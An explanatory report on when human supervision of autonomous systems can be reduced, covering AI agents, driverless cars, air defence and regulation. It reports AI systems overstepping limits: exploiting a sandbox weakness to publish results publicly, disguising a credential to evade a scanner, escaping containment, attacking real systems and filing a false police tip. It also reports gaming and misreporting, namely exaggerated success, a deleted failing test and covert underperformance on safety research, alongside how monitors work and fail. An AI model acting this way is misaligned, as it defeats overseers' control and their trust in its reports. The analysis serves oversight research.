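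Legislators could set the required checks by law, but Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic benefits from that position, but its experiment with paid testers supports it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The EU has delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents fall outside the high-risk category.

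### Levels of autonomy for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a five-step scale based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for advice |
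| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the log and switch the agent off |

Like the SAE levels for cars, the scale describes a person's role, but the comparison is misleading because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A developer can move the same agent from Level 1 to Level 4 by changing a setting. A Level 2 car can't become a Level 4 car that way, because it would also need to handle hazards and reach a safe stop alone. A high SAE level therefore implies demanding abilities, while a poor agent may be at a high level on this scale just because somebody has stopped supervising it.

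*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) stays closer to the SAE scale. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction, which makes it more a property of the system than of its settings. This approach is more useful than the role-based one for judging what an agent could do if its checks failed, but less useful for deciding which checks to have.

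A Level 3 driver has about ten seconds to respond to a request, but an approver can take an hour because the agent waits. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, however, because an agent that halts halfway through reorganising a database may leave the database unusable. The scale from Feng and colleagues requires an off-switch at its Level 5 but no fallback state.

One proposal is for an outside body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its model, tools and environment. A new tool would require a new certificate. This would suit graduated autonomy, because an agent's reliability at editing files does not show how it will handle payments. The test for setting the level would start with the agent working alone, then add human help in stages until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its tasks,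 which may be much less than the supervision it needs to be safe.

### What can be undone

Programmers keep old versions of their files, so they can usually reverse an agent's edits hours or days later. They can also test the new code and have a colleague read it before any customer uses it. This leaves much more time before harm becomes irreversible, so a person can supervise the finished change instead of every step. Partial oversight can therefore work for coding agents in a way that it can't for a car on a motorway.

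Review works only if the reviewer finds the fault, and agents produce a lot of code to review. Anthropic says that business customers who use its automatic approval complete about 25% more sets of code changes. A security flaw that passes review is easy to remove from the code, but removing it does not recover data that thieves have already copied.

Some actions do their damage at once.

| Action | What a person can restore | What may be lost |
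|---|---|---|
| Editing files in a project | The old version | Usually nothing |
| Overwriting a shared project's history | Whatever colleagues have copies of | Work that nobody copied |
| Deleting data from a live system | The last backup | Everything since the backup |
| Stopping other people's computing jobs | The last saved state | Hours or days of computing |
| Publishing private code or a password | Secrecy of a new password | Secrecy of the code |
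| Sending a message or a payment | Perhaps the money | The recipient has read the message |

Anthropic has seen agents attempt several of these. One agent, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier blocked both attempts. In an earlier case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project, and the agent deleted them from the shared server.

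Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also argue that a check is too late if it comes after the agent has made the payment or sent the message. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, the points at which someone could stop it in 6, and ways to recover from a mistake in 2. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public, and the sample was not representative. But a customer choosing an agent from such documents would struggle to find out whether a person could stop a harmful action in time.

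Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough for a person to check them all. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside customers. In a run of 600 actions, that would be about five, which a person could review in less than two minutes at 20 seconds each. Ten such runs would take 16 minutes. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each action separately, and several steps that look harmless on their own can together do something that nobody can undo.

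The software must first recognise which five actions to ask about. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will not label deleting it as irreversible, and a classifier that sees only the command may not either. Developers can rely less on these labels by making more actions reversible. They can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, move deleted files to a recovery folder, or have the agent practise on a copy of the data. They can also withhold the live system's passwords from the agent and carry out the last step themselves, which takes a few minutes per release.

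## AI agents doing research inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents to develop the next AI models by writing training code, running experiments and looking for faults in training runs. The reviewer of an ordinary code change usually knows what the program should do, but in research nobody knows the right answer in advance. An agent may also reach an answer by a method its supervisor cannot follow. Some agents work on the systems that train and monitor other models, so their mistakes can weaken the supervision of those models.

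### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The share also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs trained models and delivers their output.

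An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier read the agents' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The company updated its method for the November comparison. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they have learned which ones agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

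Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes is reasonable for measuring progress, but those sessions are probably the hardest to supervise, because even afterwards it is unclear whether the agent did the job. The figures therefore cover the easier part of the supervisor's work.

People were still steering much of the agents' work. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But the volume of that work has grown quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. At that rate, a researcher who did nothing but review would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

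### Checking a result without following the work

Supervisors can sometimes check an agent's result without following how the agent found it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for adjusting the size of the training steps. Anyone could test the schedule by training a model with it and counting the steps, and several later record entries built on it.

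Checking the result would not have revealed how the model behaved along the way. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this stage, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and used it to publish the result. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it.

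The same model once disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause the run so the user can review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything it missed was low-severity.

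A lot of research has no score like the number of training steps. An expert has to think about whether a safety test is well designed, for example, and an agent's confident summary may discourage them from doing so. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for agents that exaggerated their success, and found severe cases in 1.8% of about 4,800 public coding sessions. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. The rate was only 0.1% in sessions from Zhang's own organisation, the AI evaluator Transluce, so it may depend a lot on who is using the agents and for what. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

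### The September escape and the October report

OpenAI had already had a serious failure in July, when agents being tested for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded with tighter isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training.

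On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

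In this case the supervisors noticed the problem quickly, but the control they were relying on did not work. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had already happened. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and now trains them without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new run.

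Anthropic's supervision failed in a different way. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

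### Stopping is faster than noticing

OpenAI can now halt a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, using a system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The software can reuse a recent check for a short time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests, so the agents stop.

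Suppose an agent takes two actions a second.

| Delay | Length | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room, from order to halt | 35 seconds | 70 |
| First alert on 20 September | Up to 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Failed shutdown on 20 September | 2.5 hours | 18,000 |
| A two-month delay in noticing | 61 days | 10.5 million |

The last row assumes that the agent keeps running. An agent that sends one false tip and then stops has taken only one harmful action, but people can't withdraw the tip or prevent the next one until they know about it.

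In August OpenAI set itself a target, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), of sending an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the job if they can't. That allows up to an hour before anyone gives the order to stop, or 7,200 actions at the assumed rate. Cutting Control Room's 35 seconds to zero would shorten the whole process by about 1%. The hour starts only when a monitor detects something, so the rule would not have helped with a tip that no monitor flagged.

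A faster approach is to block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a person. The delay is effectively zero for attempts the classifier recognises, but Anthropic still depends on finding the rest later.

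### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This record, called a chain of thought, helps the models with hard problems and lets supervisors see what a model is planning, sometimes before it does anything.

The record is especially useful for telling a deliberate act from a mistake. When OpenAI's long-running model disguised the credential, it wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing so to get round the scanner. Someone who saw only the commands would have had to infer that intent. Written reasoning can therefore help with the condition of understanding even when the research is too difficult for the supervisor, because a person who cannot follow a proof can still understand a sentence about avoiding a scanner.

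Research, including work by Anthropic, has found that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. But if training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

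*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December 2026, their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this is now happening, as models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, so its monitoring does not depend entirely on what the model writes. These detectors could still work if written reasoning became useless. But a person can judge much less from a detector's warning than from a sentence in which the model states its plan.

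### AI systems that watch other AI systems

The companies handle the volume of work mainly by having AI systems do most of the monitoring. At OpenAI, detectors run on every token, or fragment of text, that a monitored model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the run as a whole. The investigators look for signs of unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and they alert people only after this review. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

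The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search that found four cases in which models reached the open internet. Reading all the transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years, so people could not do this monitoring themselves. In the four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems, which it then attacked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

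People who read a random sample of sessions are likely to find common faults but not rare ones. If agents severely exaggerate their success in 1.8% of sessions, someone who reads 100 random sessions has an 84% chance of seeing at least one example. But if a model reached the internet in ten of the 481 million transcripts, even a random sample of a million would have only a 2% chance of including one. People therefore need software to find the rare cases, which may be the most serious.

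The monitors can fail too. Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report from October, writes that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of 1,000 harmful actions and misses 100. A second, equally good monitor whose errors are independent would catch 90 of those, leaving ten. If the second is a similar model that misses the same kinds of actions, it might catch none of them. A company that uses its own models to monitor its own agents should therefore test how far the monitors' errors overlap. Anthropic's test with paid coders made it possible to compare the errors of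 people and software in this way.

### Whether this is still human oversight

AI companies can reasonably argue that their research agents are still under partial human oversight. People write the rules that the monitors enforce, receive the alerts and make the final decision. OpenAI says people also set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In its data up to August, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying humans are "still central to AI development".

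On this view, people don't need to follow every step. They control the research by choosing its goals, limiting what agents can reach, checking samples and halting work when something looks wrong. OpenAI has halted work for this reason several times. In September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) that this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Halting is also much safer here than in most other deployments, because a paused experiment wastes time and money but doesn't block an ambulance or let a missile through.

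The opposing argument is that people can act only on what the monitors show them. By the standard that Human Rights Watch applies to weapons, a person is on the loop for actions that a monitor flags in time for the person to stop them, but out of the loop for actions the monitor misses, even with a stop button that works in 35 seconds.

Setting goals and limits also gives people less control than it seems to. The model in the training contest had a clear goal and an explicit limit on where to post its results, and it broke the limit while pursuing the goal. These controls protect people only if AI agents obey the limits, or if someone finds out quickly when they don't.

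### Competition between the companies

Critics of the companies' approach worry that competition will gradually weaken all four controls. A company that reads more transcripts or pauses more often will develop models more slowly than a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its safety rules, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the document.

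The companies' leaders share some of this concern. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a joint pause with rivals, though Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that agreement may be difficult. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping. TechSpot reports that calls for a slowdown have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models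 after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

OpenAI's own data show that a halt can have less effect than it appears to. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power assigned to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but about 85% of that lost computing power went to other models. The total amount of training hardly changed, so the restriction mostly shifted research to those models. This was not necessarily unsafe, since they were less capable than Astra.

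Some evidence points towards stronger controls. OpenAI accepted the burden of monitoring and of pausing its most capable models in a year of intense competition. It also faces legal pressure from California, which has sued it over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. But these controls came after embarrassing failures, and whether they would last through a long period without further failures is uncertain.

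The share of agents' work that humans review could also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose a team reads 10% of its agents' transcripts when the agents work as many hours as the people do. If the agents' hours grow to 3.1 times the people's and the team spends the same time reading, it covers only about 3%. Agents' hours at OpenAI grew at least that much between the start of June and mid-August. A company could prevent the decline by committing to review a fixed share of its agents' work, but it would have to hire more reviewers or run fewer agents.

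## What must be shown before the human is removed

Companies that want to stop supervising a machine usually cite its good record under supervision. That record includes only the errors the supervisor missed, so it can look excellent even when the machine makes many dangerous mistakes.

### Errors that supervisors hide

Rearranging the earlier formula for harm under supervision gives the harm to expect once the supervisor has gone:

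harm without a supervisor = harm with a supervisor ÷ (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a fleet causes one harm per million hours and its supervisors catch 99% of dangerous errors. The machines must be making 100 dangerous errors per million hours, which would cause about 100 harms without supervisors.

| Catch rate | Harms per million hours with supervisors | Harms per million hours without |
|---|---|---|
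| 14% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |

The better the supervisors, the less the record shows about the machine itself. The top row uses roughly the catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study. Supervisors with that rate catch so little that the supervised record is a fair guide to how the machine would do alone.

If supervisors caused some of the harm, for example by grabbing the wheel, removing them would also remove that harm. If they caused a fifth of the harm in the 99% case, the machines alone would cause 80 harms per million hours instead of 100.

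An operator can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, but a high catch rate is hard to measure precisely enough to predict how much harm the machines would cause without supervisors. Suppose supervisors catch 99 of 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share they miss runs from 0.025% to 5.4%. If the supervised machines cause one harm per million hours, they might cause anywhere from 18 to about 4,000 per million hours alone.

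### Replays and shadow mode

A more direct method is to test what would have happened without each intervention. Engineers take a car's recording up to the moment the driver took over, rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software keep driving. Suppose safety drivers intervened 2,000 times in a million hours, and the car hits something in 99 of the replays. Engineers can then add the one real crash and count 100 dangerous errors without estimating the catch rate.

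The result depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. If the simulated pedestrian always jumps out of the way in time, the software will look safer than it is. Replays also leave out unnoticed errors that happened to do no harm, such as running a red light at an empty junction. Engineers have to search the rest of the recordings for these errors.

Software agents are easier to replay, because a company can often rebuild the files and programs the agent was using. OpenAI did something similar when it reran earlier cases of misbehaviour to test its new monitoring. But a language model may act differently each time it runs, so the company has to repeat each case many times and count how often the agent does damage.

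In shadow mode, the software receives live data and makes decisions, but a person does the work and nothing carries out the software's decisions. Engineers then look at where the two disagreed. A Patriot battery could have run its automatic mode this way over Iraq, with the launchers disconnected, and recorded every friendly aircraft it would have fired at. This is the safest way to find errors in the software's individual decisions.

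Shadow mode is worse at finding errors that build up. If the software would steer slightly too far left, the human driver still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software is never tested in the positions its own steering would lead to. Engineers can test for these errors in simulation or on a closed track, but eventually the software has to drive on public roads.

### How much a clean record proves

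Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A machine that completes 1,000 trials without failing could therefore still fail up to three times per 1,000. The trials have to be independent. The 720 failed attacks on Anthropic's classifier were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the limit was 3 ÷ 72, not 3 ÷ 720.

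The Army could feasibly test whether Patriot meets the limit. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot wrongly engaged about one friendly flight in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that a new version does better, the Army would need to run it in shadow mode for about 61,500 friendly flights without a wrong engagement. That would take 45 days if traffic were as heavy as in that war.

Deaths on the road are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that theirs was lower:

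3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered nearly that distance by June 2026, but they had used many versions of the software and had some serious crashes.

One death during the test raises the distance needed to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper limit, requires observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before the public used them, and that developers also needed other methods.

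### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a more general argument about software in aircraft and other critical systems. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an aircraft to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

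A long clean record also predicts less than people tend to assume. If an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate, treating every value as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure

chance of no failure in the next s hours = t ÷ (t + s)

So after a thousand clean hours, a system has only an even chance of another thousand. To be 99% sure that it will get through the next ten hours, the assessor first needs to see 990 clean hours.

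An assessor who already had good reason to trust the software could accept a much shorter test, but most of the confidence would then come from those earlier reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, such as careful development, backup systems and a decline in failures as engineers fixed faults. They thought combining them would help, but not enough to establish failure rates as low as one in a billion.

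Airliners are extremely safe, but airlines learned this from decades of flying them in service. That record does not show that anyone could have proved their safety from tests beforehand.

Many machines also don't need such a low failure rate. If an agent damages one in every 1,000 files it edits and the developer can restore each one, the failures are only a nuisance. An operator who can't prove that a machine is safe enough can sometimes make its failures less serious instead.

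### Building a safety case

Engineers can combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, as Waymo does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a car will seldom hit pedestrians at night, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

A safety claim that is impractical to test directly can become practical to test in parts. Suppose a car's driving software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a separate emergency brake fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, the car crashes once in 10 million hours. Testing that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a crash, but 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error and 3,000 brake tests without a failure would be enough to set a limit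 on each part's failure rate.

The car's safety then depends on the software and the brake failing independently. If 1% of the software's errors have a cause that also disables the brake, such as fog that blinds both sets of sensors, the car crashes about 11 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The most important evidence in a safety case is therefore often that the backup works when the main system has failed.

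The case must also state the operating limits within which it holds and show that the machine can detect when it is leaving them. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US workshops, stresses that assurance depends on context and is never final. It calls for every assurance argument to state what it does not guarantee.

Anthropic's experiments with an office vending machine run by its Claude model show that a system that does well in one setting can fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that after a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in the company's own offices. The same system, doing the same job for different customers at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

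The systems that detect a violation and stop the machine have to work separately from it. In Tempe, the software that failed to recognise a pedestrian also decided when to sound the alarm. At OpenAI in September, a separate monitor detected the escaped model, but the automatic shutdown failed. A company should therefore regularly test the whole sequence, from planting a violation to confirming that the machine has stopped.

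Outsiders can check these arrangements too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which matter because OpenAI controls the assessors' access.

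### Removing people in stages

No safety case will foresee everything, so an operator should remove supervisors from a small part of the work first. The formula for predicting clean hours is a rough guide to how fast to expand. After a million clean miles without a driver, the chance of driving another million without a failure is 50%, while the chance of driving another 100,000 is 91%. Starting small limits the harm done before anyone discovers a problem, though it doesn't make the machine safer.

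The operator also needs to be able to restore human supervision, which means deciding in advance which events would bring supervisors back and keeping enough trained people to do the job. Uber could put a second employee in each car after the crash in Tempe because it still had a testing programme. A company that had dismissed all its safety drivers two years earlier could not do this quickly. Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade also applies to former supervisors.

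A named person must also be responsible for stopping the machine, and should have the authority to do so without the agreement of whoever would lose money from a pause. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This makes clear who decides about a release, but the person on duty also needs to be able to stop a run in the middle of the night.

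### Where a machine goes when it fails

Without a supervisor, a machine has to reach its fallback state alone, even after some of its own parts have failed.

| Machine | Fallback state | What it needs to get there | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stopped out of traffic | Brakes, steering, power and sensors that survive a single failure | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
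| Air-defence weapon | Holding fire | Launchers that need a positive signal to fire | An incoming missile gets through |
| Attack drone | Attack abandoned, warhead disarmed | Enough power and navigation to leave or land | It falls on someone, or the enemy captures it |
| Software agent | Paused, with its work saved and its access withdrawn | Controls outside the model, and changes it can reverse | A half-finished change leaves a system unusable, or a message has already gone |

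The car has the best-understood fallback state, and engineers can test it thousands of times on a track. A software agent could have the safest one, because a paused program does nothing, but only if its designers have ensured that pausing it doesn't leave important systems half changed.

An air-defence weapon under attack has no safe fallback state, because holding fire can be as deadly as firing at the wrong target. Anyone who wants to remove its crew therefore has to measure how often the weapon would shoot down friendly aircraft and how often it would let missiles through, and compare both rates with the crew's. Changing the firing threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other.

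### The new rules for driverless cars

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted two matching texts on automated driving that differ in legal status. The first, a global technical regulation, has existed since the vote, but it binds drivers and carmakers only where a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to start that process for all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

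The second text, UN Regulation 185, covers the mutual recognition of approvals and was still a draft in early December 2026. According to the United Nations, it will count as adopted when the objection period ends in January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

Both texts require the manufacturer to submit a safety case. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and must show that their simulators and other test tools are credible. According to UN News, they must keep monitoring and reporting on the cars' performance after the cars go on sale. AUTOCRYPT adds that if a car needs a person to take over and nobody responds, it must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, much as UN Regulation 157 requires.

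The texts use a competent and careful human driver as their standard but do not define that standard as a number of crashes. Proposed guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, allowing for differences between countries. It would not recommend one method over another. This is sensible while nobody knows the best method, but two authorities could then reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

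In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The rules specify what a company must argue and document, but the authorities still have to decide whether the argument is good enough.

National and regional rules follow a similar pattern. The European Union requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, and it requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes while stopping if the driver fails to take over.

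UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, goes into more detail about the safety case. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision and lists the hazards and arguments that a company must address. It also requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements during use that would reveal wrong assumptions in the safety case. Like the UN rules, it sets no maximum crash rate.

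### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight but does not specify what evidence would justify removing it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs of failure, override its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

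These duties cover most of the conditions for supervision, including understanding and a working control. But Article 14 does not require the provider to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Manheim and Homewood criticise the act for assuming, without evidence, that oversight is effective. In their view, the most basic requirement of oversight is the ability to detect failures, so a provider that has never tested that ability has not shown that its overseers can do their job.

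Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. It will cover few of the machines in the earlier examples, because the act excludes military systems, leaves out many agents, and leaves cars largely to the rules on vehicle approval. For weapons, the closest American equivalent is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

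### Thresholds in the AI companies' safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have their own rules about what they must do as models become more capable. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Those conditions mostly concern what a model could do, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The policies cover whether people can still supervise the model in much less detail.

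OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". So OpenAI treats the ability to work without a person as part of the danger. But the threshold doesn't establish whether a person watching Astra would notice it doing something harmful.

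Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to requiring a safety case. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Monitoring could be part of that case, but the policy did not specify when it would no longer count.

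Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework came closest to defining such a point. It described two levels of a model's ability to reason about its situation and act stealthily. At the first, the model might undermine human control unless the company added safeguards, chiefly automated monitoring of its written reasoning. At the second, those safeguards would no longer be enough, and the framework left the question of what should replace them to future research.

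None of the three frameworks therefore gave both a measurable point at which human oversight stops counting as a safeguard and a tested replacement for it. Companies also revise these documents often. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's rewrite followed Astra's approach to the Critical threshold.

The rules on internal use matter especially because companies use AI research agents internally for months before any customer sees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to internally used models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. That is the right risk to single out, but the people deciding which cases qualify may not know that oversight has failed.

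### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

After its research model escaped in September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and being scored on the results. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and incident investigations.

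A conventional safety case supports a decision to deploy, but a model in training can already do damage if it reaches the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, had applied safety cases to development as well as deployment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

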